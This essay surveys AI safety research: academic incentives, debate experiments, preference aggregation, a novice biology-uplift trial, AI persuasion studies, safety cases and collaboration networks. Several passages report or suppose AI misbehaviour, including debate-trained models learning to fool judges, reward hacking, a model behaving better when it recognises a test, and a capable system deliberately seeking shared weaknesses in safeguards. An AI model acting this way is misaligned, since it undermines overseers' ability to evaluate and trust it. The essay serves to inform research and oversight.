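An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, and a university typically decides on tenure about six years after hiring a professor. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used to train frontier language models increases about 3,000-fold during a five-year doctorate. A student who plans a thesis around the weaknesses of one model will probably finish after developers have stopped using it.

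Peer review adds a shorter delay. Researchers submit papers to NeurIPS in May, learn the result in September and present in December. Most post their papers online before review, so the delay has less effect on when others can read the work than on when the researchers get credit, which students need for jobs and professors need for tenure.

The incentives are probably a bigger problem than the delays. Junior academics need to get papers accepted regularly, which favours established topics with standard tests. Research on scheming and on monitoring AI systems has grown at the three conferences from almost nothing a few years ago. Working on such topics before they have an audience is a larger career risk for an untenured professor than for an employee of a safety nonprofit.

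Short fellowships have become the usual way around this. Programmes such as MATS pay people to spend a few months on a safety project with an experienced mentor, often from a company or nonprofit. The programmes can follow the field closely because each new group starts with new questions. MATS says that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The best programmes are so selective that some of those people would have entered the field anyway.

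Fellowships are better at starting careers than at completing a researcher's education. Perhaps 2,000 people or more will finish one in 2026, several times the number of full-time technical researchers in the 2025 headcount. The field doesn't have enough senior people to supervise them all, and employers want staff who can work independently. Leech counted senior researchers among academia's main advantages. Buck replied that they might not have useful advice about safety, and that most students doing safety research at universities had supervisors with little insight into long-term alignment. The growth of the field since 2020 has probably weakened his objection, but a professor who has just moved into safety may know less about it than a good fellow does.

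*The role of academia in AI safety* argues that the field needs machine learning experts more than enthusiastic volunteers, and that the work will not get done without universities. How convincing this is depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. As Leech noted, someone who expects them within a few years should not spend those years building an academic career. But universities, even if very inefficient, can still seem likely to contribute a lot to someone who expects dangerous systems in a century.

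The timetable also matters less for some questions. A proof remains valid when a company releases a new model. Several of the topics that Strauss and colleagues found neglected need slow research. Finding out whether people become dependent on chatbots requires following users for years, which a doctoral student can do but a fellow with a three-month project cannot. The chatbot will be out of date by the end, but the findings about users' loneliness, habits and relationships will still be useful.

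## What have other disciplines given AI safety?

Some questions about AI safety are about people and institutions. For example, a company that trains a model on human judgements needs to know when people judge badly, and a government worried about biological weapons needs to know what a beginner with a chatbot can do in a laboratory. Researchers can't answer these questions with machine learning alone, so they have borrowed methods from psychology, voting theory, medicine, political science and safety engineering.

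Many alignment methods learn from people's answers to questions, and people answer badly when they are biased, lack expertise or face a problem too large to think through. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argues that only experiments on people can show how badly they answer and which ways of asking help. Irving and Askell wanted to begin these experiments before the AI was ready, with people playing the part of the AI systems. A post with the same title on OpenAI's website advertised full-time jobs for social scientists at the company.

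In the same year, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) made the broader argument in *Machine behaviour* that researchers should study AI systems much as biologists study animals, by watching what they do in their surroundings as well as examining how they work inside. A video recommender may behave well in tests and differently once millions of people react to its choices and it learns from their reactions. The engineers who built such systems did most of the research on how the systems behaved, and few had training in behavioural science.

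### Psychology: can a weaker judge find the right answer?

Irving and Askell concentrated on debate, a method that Irving and others had proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system suggests Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this without already knowing about passports. Proponents hope that lying will be a losing strategy because an opponent can expose the lie.

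Irving and Askell suspected that debate would make good judges better and bad judges worse, because the debaters would learn to exploit a weak judge's biases. They called this only an intuition.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about texts that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). Khan and colleagues also tested "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

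The hidden text gave debate an advantage, since the debaters knew something the judge didn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies in which debate without this advantage did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Their own experiment had no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

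Judges who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate group began below chance and ended slightly above it. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards. The rise is unlikely to be luck, but with so few judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. If the debate had only made all the judges doubt their beliefs and guess at random, about half of the improvement would still have appeared.

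When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Developers would rather use AI judges, which are faster and cheaper than people, but debate had mixed results with them. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Irving and Askell's threshold could explain Gemma's drop but not the difference between the other two models, which started with almost the same accuracy.

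How much debate helps also depends on the judge's prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19, and debate beat consultancy mainly among those who already accepted the scientific consensus. Debate made sceptics less overconfident but otherwise helped them little.

Consultancy is also easy for debate to beat, because the consultant must defend a false answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a tougher comparison, in which the judge reads two separate arguments that don't respond to each other. If debate does no better than that, the exchange between the debaters has added nothing.

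Researchers have recently moved from testing debate to training models with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a critic's arguments to help a weak judge decide how much to reward an answer. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debate training led to less reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring) than ordinary training on AI feedback. They cite another in which the debaters improved at mathematics but also learned to fool the judge.

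### Social choice: whose preferences does a model learn?

Irving and Askell mostly discussed learning one person's values, because that was already difficult. Companies train their models on comparisons made by many people who disagree, and usually fit a single reward to all the comparisons. This resolves the disagreements somehow, even if the developer hasn't thought about it, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, shows how.

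Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule from 18th-century France. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to a first choice, 1 to a second and 0 to a third. Suppose 51 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 49 people rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
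|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to both of the others.

The result follows from the Bradley–Terry model, which preference training uses to connect choices with rewards. Let *p*(*i*, *j*) be the share of people who prefer answer *i* to answer *j*, and let *r*(*i*) be the reward that training gives to answer *i*. If people compare every pair equally often, the rewards that best explain their choices satisfy this equation for each answer *i*:

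sum over the other answers *j* of *p*(*i*, *j*) = sum over the same *j* of 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*))))

The left-hand side is the Borda total divided by the number of people. For A it is 0.51 + 0.51, or 1.02, and for B it is 0.49 + 1, or 1.49. The right-hand side is larger for answers with higher rewards, so the answer with the most Borda points must also get the highest reward.

Solving the equations gives rewards of about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. These rewards predict that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do. One scale of rewards cannot represent two groups with opposite tastes, and the fitted rewards do not show that there were two groups.

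B may still be the better answer. Nearly half of these people rank A last, and nobody ranks B last, so a developer who wanted a compromise might choose B on purpose. But the choice also depends on C, which hardly anybody wants. If people compare only A and B, A wins by 51 to 49. So the answers a developer happens to include in the comparisons can change which one the model learns to prefer.

The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 51 people falsely put B last, the totals become 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, and they get the answer they wanted. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's answers might.

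No other voting rule solves all of these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid making one voter a dictator. Developers therefore have to decide which failings to accept.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) want developers to decide openly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, they argue that voting theory can help with these decisions. The analogy with elections is imperfect, because an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can give endless answers that nobody has ranked. A voting rule does not predict what people would think of an answer they haven't seen.

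Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a more modest change: predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that people disagree or were judging by different standards. In their experiments, a chatbot that avoided answers with uncertain scores was harder to trick into giving harmful ones. Irving and Askell had proposed something similar in principle, writing that when people disagree, a system could choose an action that is reasonable on either view or leave the decision to people.

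### Medicine: does a chatbot help a beginner in the laboratory?

Language models do very well on written biology tests, and some outperform experts. Developers and governments therefore fear that the models could help untrained people make biological weapons. But these tests measure what a model knows, and a beginner in a laboratory also has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and handle the equipment.

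Medical researchers face a similar problem, because a drug that works in a test tube may not work in patients. They assign patients at random to receive the drug or not, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) applied this method to AI in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

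They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety filters were off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no protocols and no teaching beyond training in safety and in using language models. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

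Hong and colleagues also borrowed safeguards against wishful thinking. They registered their main measure before the trial started, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group each sample came from. They counted participants who dropped out as failures.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without AI (6.6%). In the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

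So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help might also reduce success. The upper limit is more useful for policy because it means a tenfold increase is very unlikely for these people and these models. But they caution against treating the result as a worst case. A determined group could practise for longer, and developers have released more capable models since the summer of 2025.

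The Frontier Model Forum, a body created by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and registering the main measure in advance limited anyone's ability to adjust the result. Even so, repeating the trial with newer models and only public money would be valuable.

### Political science: can AI change people's minds?

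Political scientists have long measured persuasion by asking people for their views, exposing a random half to a campaign message or a canvasser's visit, and asking again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The researchers worked at universities and at the UK's AI Security Institute.

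In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, among them four world champions. They helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later experiments added coaching for the debaters and tested professional canvassers.

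| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped slightly, but the debaters' improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance.

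The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims. But this comparison did not randomise the number of claims, so something else about long, fast messages could be responsible.

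AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. In the final experiment, people talked to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The shift in opinion from AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate follow-up about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a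 stranger, and it is harder to keep a voter talking for 14 minutes when they can close the chat window.

These results bear on whether people can supervise AI systems. Like the consultants in debate experiments, the AI persuaders had no opponent. People could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. An AI arguing for its overseers' approval would have the same advantage of being able to make many claims quickly. Debate might counter this by supplying an equally fast opponent, although a judge would then have twice as many claims to assess.

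### Safety engineering: can developers argue that a model is safe?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry first formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and industries such as aviation and railways use versions of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them for frontier models, both in companies' own decisions and in regulation. A safety case requires the developer to show why a system is safe, so an absence of known problems isn't enough.

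A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. It divides this into smaller claims, each with supporting evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is relevant. The trial by Hong and colleagues could be evidence that a model gives beginners little help. But the case would also need an argument that a result from beginners using mid-2025 models applies to a newer model, and a separate argument covering trained biologists.

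*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what such an argument might look like for an AI system more capable than its supervisors. It rests on four claims:

- The system has become good at the debate game.
- Good play in that game means that the system is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest once people are using it.
- The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

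The experiments with judges are mainly relevant to the second claim. If debaters can win by fooling the judge, playing well is poor evidence of honesty. The sketch treats this and other gaps as open research problems, so it describes what a developer would have to show and doesn't certify any system.

Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), from a University of York centre for safe AI, object that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous to justify its release. In other industries, the case begins with the first designs and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. An equivalent case for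 AI would justify the choices of training data and methods before training began.

Feakins and colleagues also found weaknesses in the arguments themselves. In one template for showing that a model can't carry out new kinds of cyberattack, test results support the claim directly, with no argument for why those tests are enough. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a document that justifies a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that gathering evidence about risks throughout development is what a proper safety case is for.

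Even with better practice, some difficulties of applying safety cases to AI would remain. Engineers who design a cooling system can measure how often a pump fails and calculate what happens when it does, but nobody can yet do the same for a model's weights. Anthropic's experiments with its Jacobian lens also suggest that a model may behave better because it recognises a test, whereas a pump works the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

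Calculations about backup systems are also harder to transfer to AI. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million attempts. If one in ten failures of the first safeguard also defeats the second, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts, 100 times as often. Nuclear engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure, such as a flood that would disable two pumps. A capable AI system might deliberately search for such a weakness, so past failure rates could be a poor guide to what it will do next.

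AI safety cases also lack an outside authority. A British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission to run the plant. An AI company that approves its own safety case has adopted the method without the outside approval that gives other people a reason to believe the conclusion.

### Which borrowings changed what developers do?

Safety cases have probably changed the most, at least at OpenAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written them into their safety policies. In its September 2026 guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines covered only this stage of training, not how people use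 the finished model.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before public release. This goes some way towards the continuous process that Feakins and colleagues want, but the reviewers are still OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

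Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that, at the end of November, OpenAI proposed requiring all developers in the industry to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case should, but nobody can yet enforce it.

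Randomised trials have changed the evidence more than they have changed developers' decisions. The companies' forum helped to pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues, so the industry evidently wanted the result. However, a trial takes months to run and analyse, and by the time this one appeared in February 2026, developers were making decisions about models that its participants had never used. Written tests are quicker, so a developer about to release a model will keep relying on them unless trials can start earlier or finish sooner.

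Debate has changed what safety researchers work on, but there is little public evidence that any leading developer uses debate to train its commercial models. One reason to hesitate is that results with AI judges have been weak, and human judges would be expensive at the scale of training.

Social choice theory has so far mainly changed researchers' vocabulary. They now talk about aggregating preferences, but no leading developer is known to have chosen a voting rule for its ordinary training. Anthropic went further than most in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for an experimental version of its model. The public influenced the written rules, but the experiment did not change how companies combine millions of individual preference comparisons.

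In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the company's main system for tracking severe risks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Persuasion returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. A short summary by AESOP Academy (2026), a weak source, lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks the framework covers. Hackenburg and colleagues released their results in June 2026, so the law is a more likely explanation for its return than their experiments.

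## Why do disciplines and sectors work apart, and what brings them together?

Psychologists, political scientists and safety engineers have all contributed to AI safety, but such work remains uncommon. Universities mostly hire, promote and fund researchers by discipline, so anyone who combines two disciplines risks falling short in both. Companies can hire from any discipline, but they decide which questions their staff study.

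### What it costs to cross disciplines

Universities often praise interdisciplinary research, which applies the methods of two or more disciplines to one problem, but departments decide whom to hire and have a large say in who gets tenure. A philosophy department needs someone who can teach logic or ethics and whose work other philosophers respect. If a young philosopher spends three years helping computer scientists test language models, the hiring committee may not know how to judge the results.

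Disciplines also publish differently. Computer scientists mostly write conference papers, which get a decision within months. Historians usually need a book for tenure, and economists may wait years for a leading journal to accept an article. Economists often list authors alphabetically, so a computer scientist who assumes the first author did most of the work can credit the wrong person.

Reviewers often understand only part of an interdisciplinary paper. A machine-learning expert can check how the researchers trained a model but may not notice that a survey question is leading. A psychologist may spot the leading question but be unable to check the training.

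Disciplines also use the same words to mean different things, so two people could agree to build an unbiased agent with good values and have quite different plans. To a statistician, bias is a systematic error in an estimate. To a sociologist, it usually means unfair treatment of a group, and in a neural network it is a number added to a neuron's input. In economics, an agent acts on behalf of someone else. An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, and many philosophers reserve the word for a being that acts for reasons. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward a system can expect from then on, whether or not that reward is worth having.

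Interdisciplinary projects also find it harder to get money. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals that researchers submitted to a national Australian grant scheme over five years. Each proposal named one or more of 1,238 research fields. Using a formula from ecology that measures the variety of species in a place, they scored each proposal from 0 (a single field) to 1 (an even mix of very distant fields). A project by biologists and artists would score higher than one by biochemists and geneticists. Their fitted curve is:

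chance of funding = 1 / (1 + exp(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

The chance of success is 20.5% for a score of 0 and 14.7% for a score of 1. The pattern held after accounting for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university.

Reviewers may have judged these proposals unfairly, or the proposals may have been worse. *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* (2016), a response to the study, takes the second possibility seriously and urges interdisciplinary researchers to set standards for their own work. A funding agency could test which explanation is right by sending the same proposals to a panel of specialists and a panel with experience of joint projects.

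Interdisciplinary work also seems to reduce how much researchers publish. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a 2015 draft of an article published in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied 854 scientists at American university research centres and about 30,000 of their papers. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 by the variety of fields in its bibliography and the distance between them. A score 0.1 higher was associated with 7.7% fewer papers over a career but 6.9% more citations. The same scientists also published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the result doesn't just reflect differences between scientists. Those who wrote separate papers in several disciplines published more than others, which suggests that the difficulty is in combining ideas within one paper.

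Leahey and colleagues expected reviewers to cause some of the delay, but more interdisciplinary papers did not spend longer under review at the two journals they checked. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) concludes that the main obstacle comes earlier, when people have to learn unfamiliar ideas and understand one another. Teams that had worked together before lost less time. Joining a research centre did not reduce the lost time, which is a problem for universities that create centres for this purpose.

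*Study* (Hindi, 2025), a University of Michigan news article, describes a much larger study, by Sidney Xiang and colleagues, of how reviewers respond to interdisciplinary work. It covered 128,950 submissions to 62 science journals, including rejected ones. Papers whose titles and abstracts mixed disciplines were slightly less likely to be accepted, by 1.2 percentage points for a typical difference between papers (one standard deviation), while papers that cited a wide range of disciplines were slightly more likely to be accepted, by 0.9 points. The disadvantage of mixing topics was smaller when a paper also had varied references or went to an interdisciplinary journal.

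The long-term effects on careers look more serious. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people with biomedical doctorates. Half of the 1% whose early work was most interdisciplinary had stopped publishing after about eight years. Among people whose early work was moderately interdisciplinary, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. Some may have taken good jobs outside academia, so the figures don't necessarily show failed careers. But universities lost people who could have trained the next generation, and those who stayed tended to become less interdisciplinary.

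Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, studied 32,977 people who had obtained tenure-track jobs in the United States. They measured how interdisciplinary each person's doctoral research was with the Rao–Stirling index, which Klinger and colleagues had applied to AI topics. In four broad fields, from physics to the social sciences, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 10.5% to 13.1% lower odds of a job at a top-5% university. Mathematics and computing were the exception, although interdisciplinary graduates of the highest-ranked universities seemed to be at a disadvantage even there. The study included only people who had found a post, so it cannot show how many interdisciplinary graduates found none.

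If this pattern holds in AI safety, a social scientist gains less from a joint project than a computer scientist does. A computer scientist who adds a psychology experiment to a machine-learning paper still has a machine-learning paper, but the psychologist may end up with a conference paper that her department hardly counts.

### The split between safety and ethics

One of the clearest divisions in AI research is between two groups that both want to prevent harm. Researchers in AI safety, in the narrower sense, worry about powerful systems that deceive people or escape their control. Many draw on philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who has written about the risk of human extinction. Researchers in AI ethics study harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and surveillance, and draw more on law and sociology. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial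 face-analysis systems misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

Some ethics researchers complain that work on speculative disasters takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are rarely specific enough for a developer to know what to change in a model. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values a system should serve.

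Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged to be mainly about safety or ethics. Each paper's score was the share of its matching keywords that were on the safety list, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers, and only 609 (9.5%) that mixed the two.

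They then linked people who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined two people on the same side. The figure would be about 50% if the sides were equal in size and people chose co-authors without regard to side.

The 83.1% probably exaggerates how much researchers prefer their own side, because each author's label came from their papers' scores, and co-authors share at least one paper. Two people who wrote all their papers together would get the same label whatever their interests. Someone with only pure safety papers cannot have a co-author with only pure ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random to rule out chance, but this does not correct for the similarity that shared papers create. A fairer test would label each member of a co-author pair using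 only papers written without the other. The groups are also less separate than the 83.1% suggests, since 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had published work with keywords from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connections between safety and ethics depend on very few people. Of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides, 88.1% passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. But the figure was still 86.4% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so almost any two groups in this network would depend on the same well-connected people.

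The distances between researchers are weaker evidence of a split. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. They connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore more likely to be linked this closely to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, which suggests that ethics researchers are themselves scattered. The study also left out journals and books, where many ethicists publish, and the online forums that many safety researchers use.

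### Do the groups disagree, or have they just not met?

Safety and ethics researchers may work apart because they disagree about which harms matter, or because they have different colleagues, conferences and funders. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social than intellectual, because the two groups' interests overlap. For example, both want to understand how models reach decisions, although safety researchers usually call this interpretability and ethics researchers call it transparency. But counting joint papers can't show which explanation is right, because disagreement and lack of contact would both keep people from writing papers together.

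There is good evidence that AI safety researchers form a social world of their own. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often share offices, friends and donors. The field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of advanced AI. Transformer discloses that this funder is also its own main funder. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy.

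Working outside academic conferences is fast, but it has drawbacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months of conference review are like three years at the pace of frontier AI. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and reinvent existing methods. Critics also worry that people who expect AI to turn against its makers will read too much into ambiguous behaviour if only like-minded colleagues check their work.

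People also choose their networks partly based on what they believe. Someone who expects AI to threaten humanity within ten years has good reason to join others who think the same, and less reason to spend those years studying unfair hiring software. Separate networks could therefore result from the disagreement.

Better evidence could help show whether the split comes from disagreement or lack of contact. A survey could ask both groups to divide an imaginary budget among particular harms. If their answers were similar, disagreement would be a poor explanation. A funder could also invite both groups to apply for a joint workshop and choose the participants by lottery. If those chosen later wrote more joint papers than those turned away, lack of contact was part of the problem. If they got to know one another and still wrote nothing together, disagreement would be the more likely cause. Researchers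 could also look at topics such as deepfakes, where both groups recognise the harm. If the split were just as wide there, separate networks would probably be the cause.

Without such evidence, it seems most likely that both explanations are partly right and reinforce each other, since people who rarely meet have few chances to discover where they agree.

### Who connects universities and companies?

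*What holds AI safety together*, a forum post by a group of social science doctoral students, uses a different network to show how researchers collaborate across sectors. The students chose 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 that they thought people in the field regarded as essential. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. To keep papers with dozens of authors from dominating, the students gave each pair of co-authors a link of strength 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors on the paper. A two-author paper creates a link of strength 1, while a 17-author paper gives each pair a link of 0.25.

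They then calculated centrality, which measures how important a person or institution is in connecting a network. One version, betweenness centrality, is high for a person who is on many of the shortest paths between other people. Another is high for an institution with strong links to other well-connected institutions.

Elite universities ranked highest on the measure for institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower, because their researchers collaborated less with outsiders. Even so, more than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. Fewer than 10% of the authors had several affiliations across their papers, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career.

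The method may explain some of this. Only people with several papers in the collection can connect authors from different papers, and they are also more likely to have more than one affiliation in the data. People with several affiliations would therefore tend to be more central even if changing jobs did nothing to encourage collaboration.

The students published these results while still asking readers to check the data. One reader objected that 200 papers were too few, since the MATS fellowship programme alone had contributed to about 185. The reader also suggested that fellowships, which draw mentors from other institutions, might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that fellows might list their university as their affiliation even for work done elsewhere, and they planned to compare their results with a larger collection.

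If the pattern holds up under these checks, the professors now leaving for companies could strengthen or weaken the network, depending on whether they keep publishing with their former colleagues.

### Institutes, fellowships and joint posts

Universities have tried to get around departmental boundaries by creating institutes, where researchers can pursue questions that belong to no department. For example, Stuart Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. But as Berkes and colleagues point out, institutes are often less permanent than departments, which still control hiring and promotion.

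Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005, is an extreme example. It brought philosophers and scientists together to do some of the earliest academic work on risks from advanced AI. By the institute's own account, the philosophy faculty that housed it did not let it hire or raise money from 2020 onward. It closed in 2024.

A fellowship can fund unusual work while the researcher keeps an ordinary academic post. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, runs a fellowship programme called AI2050. Fellows imagine that AI has greatly benefited society by 2050, and work on the problems that people must have solved to get there. Schmidt Sciences announced $18 million in awards in November 2025, and the previous year's group had 25 fellows. The programme covers much more than safety. One fellow is tailoring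 drug discovery to the genetic diversity of African populations, and another is applying AI to large-scale energy storage.

AI2050 has created a community of researchers from many disciplines, but nobody knows how much of their work would have happened without it. Schmidt Sciences sets the broad agenda by defining the "hard problems" and choosing the fellows, who pursue their own projects within it. This arrangement suits a professor with a permanent job better than a junior researcher, who will need a department to hire her when the funding ends.

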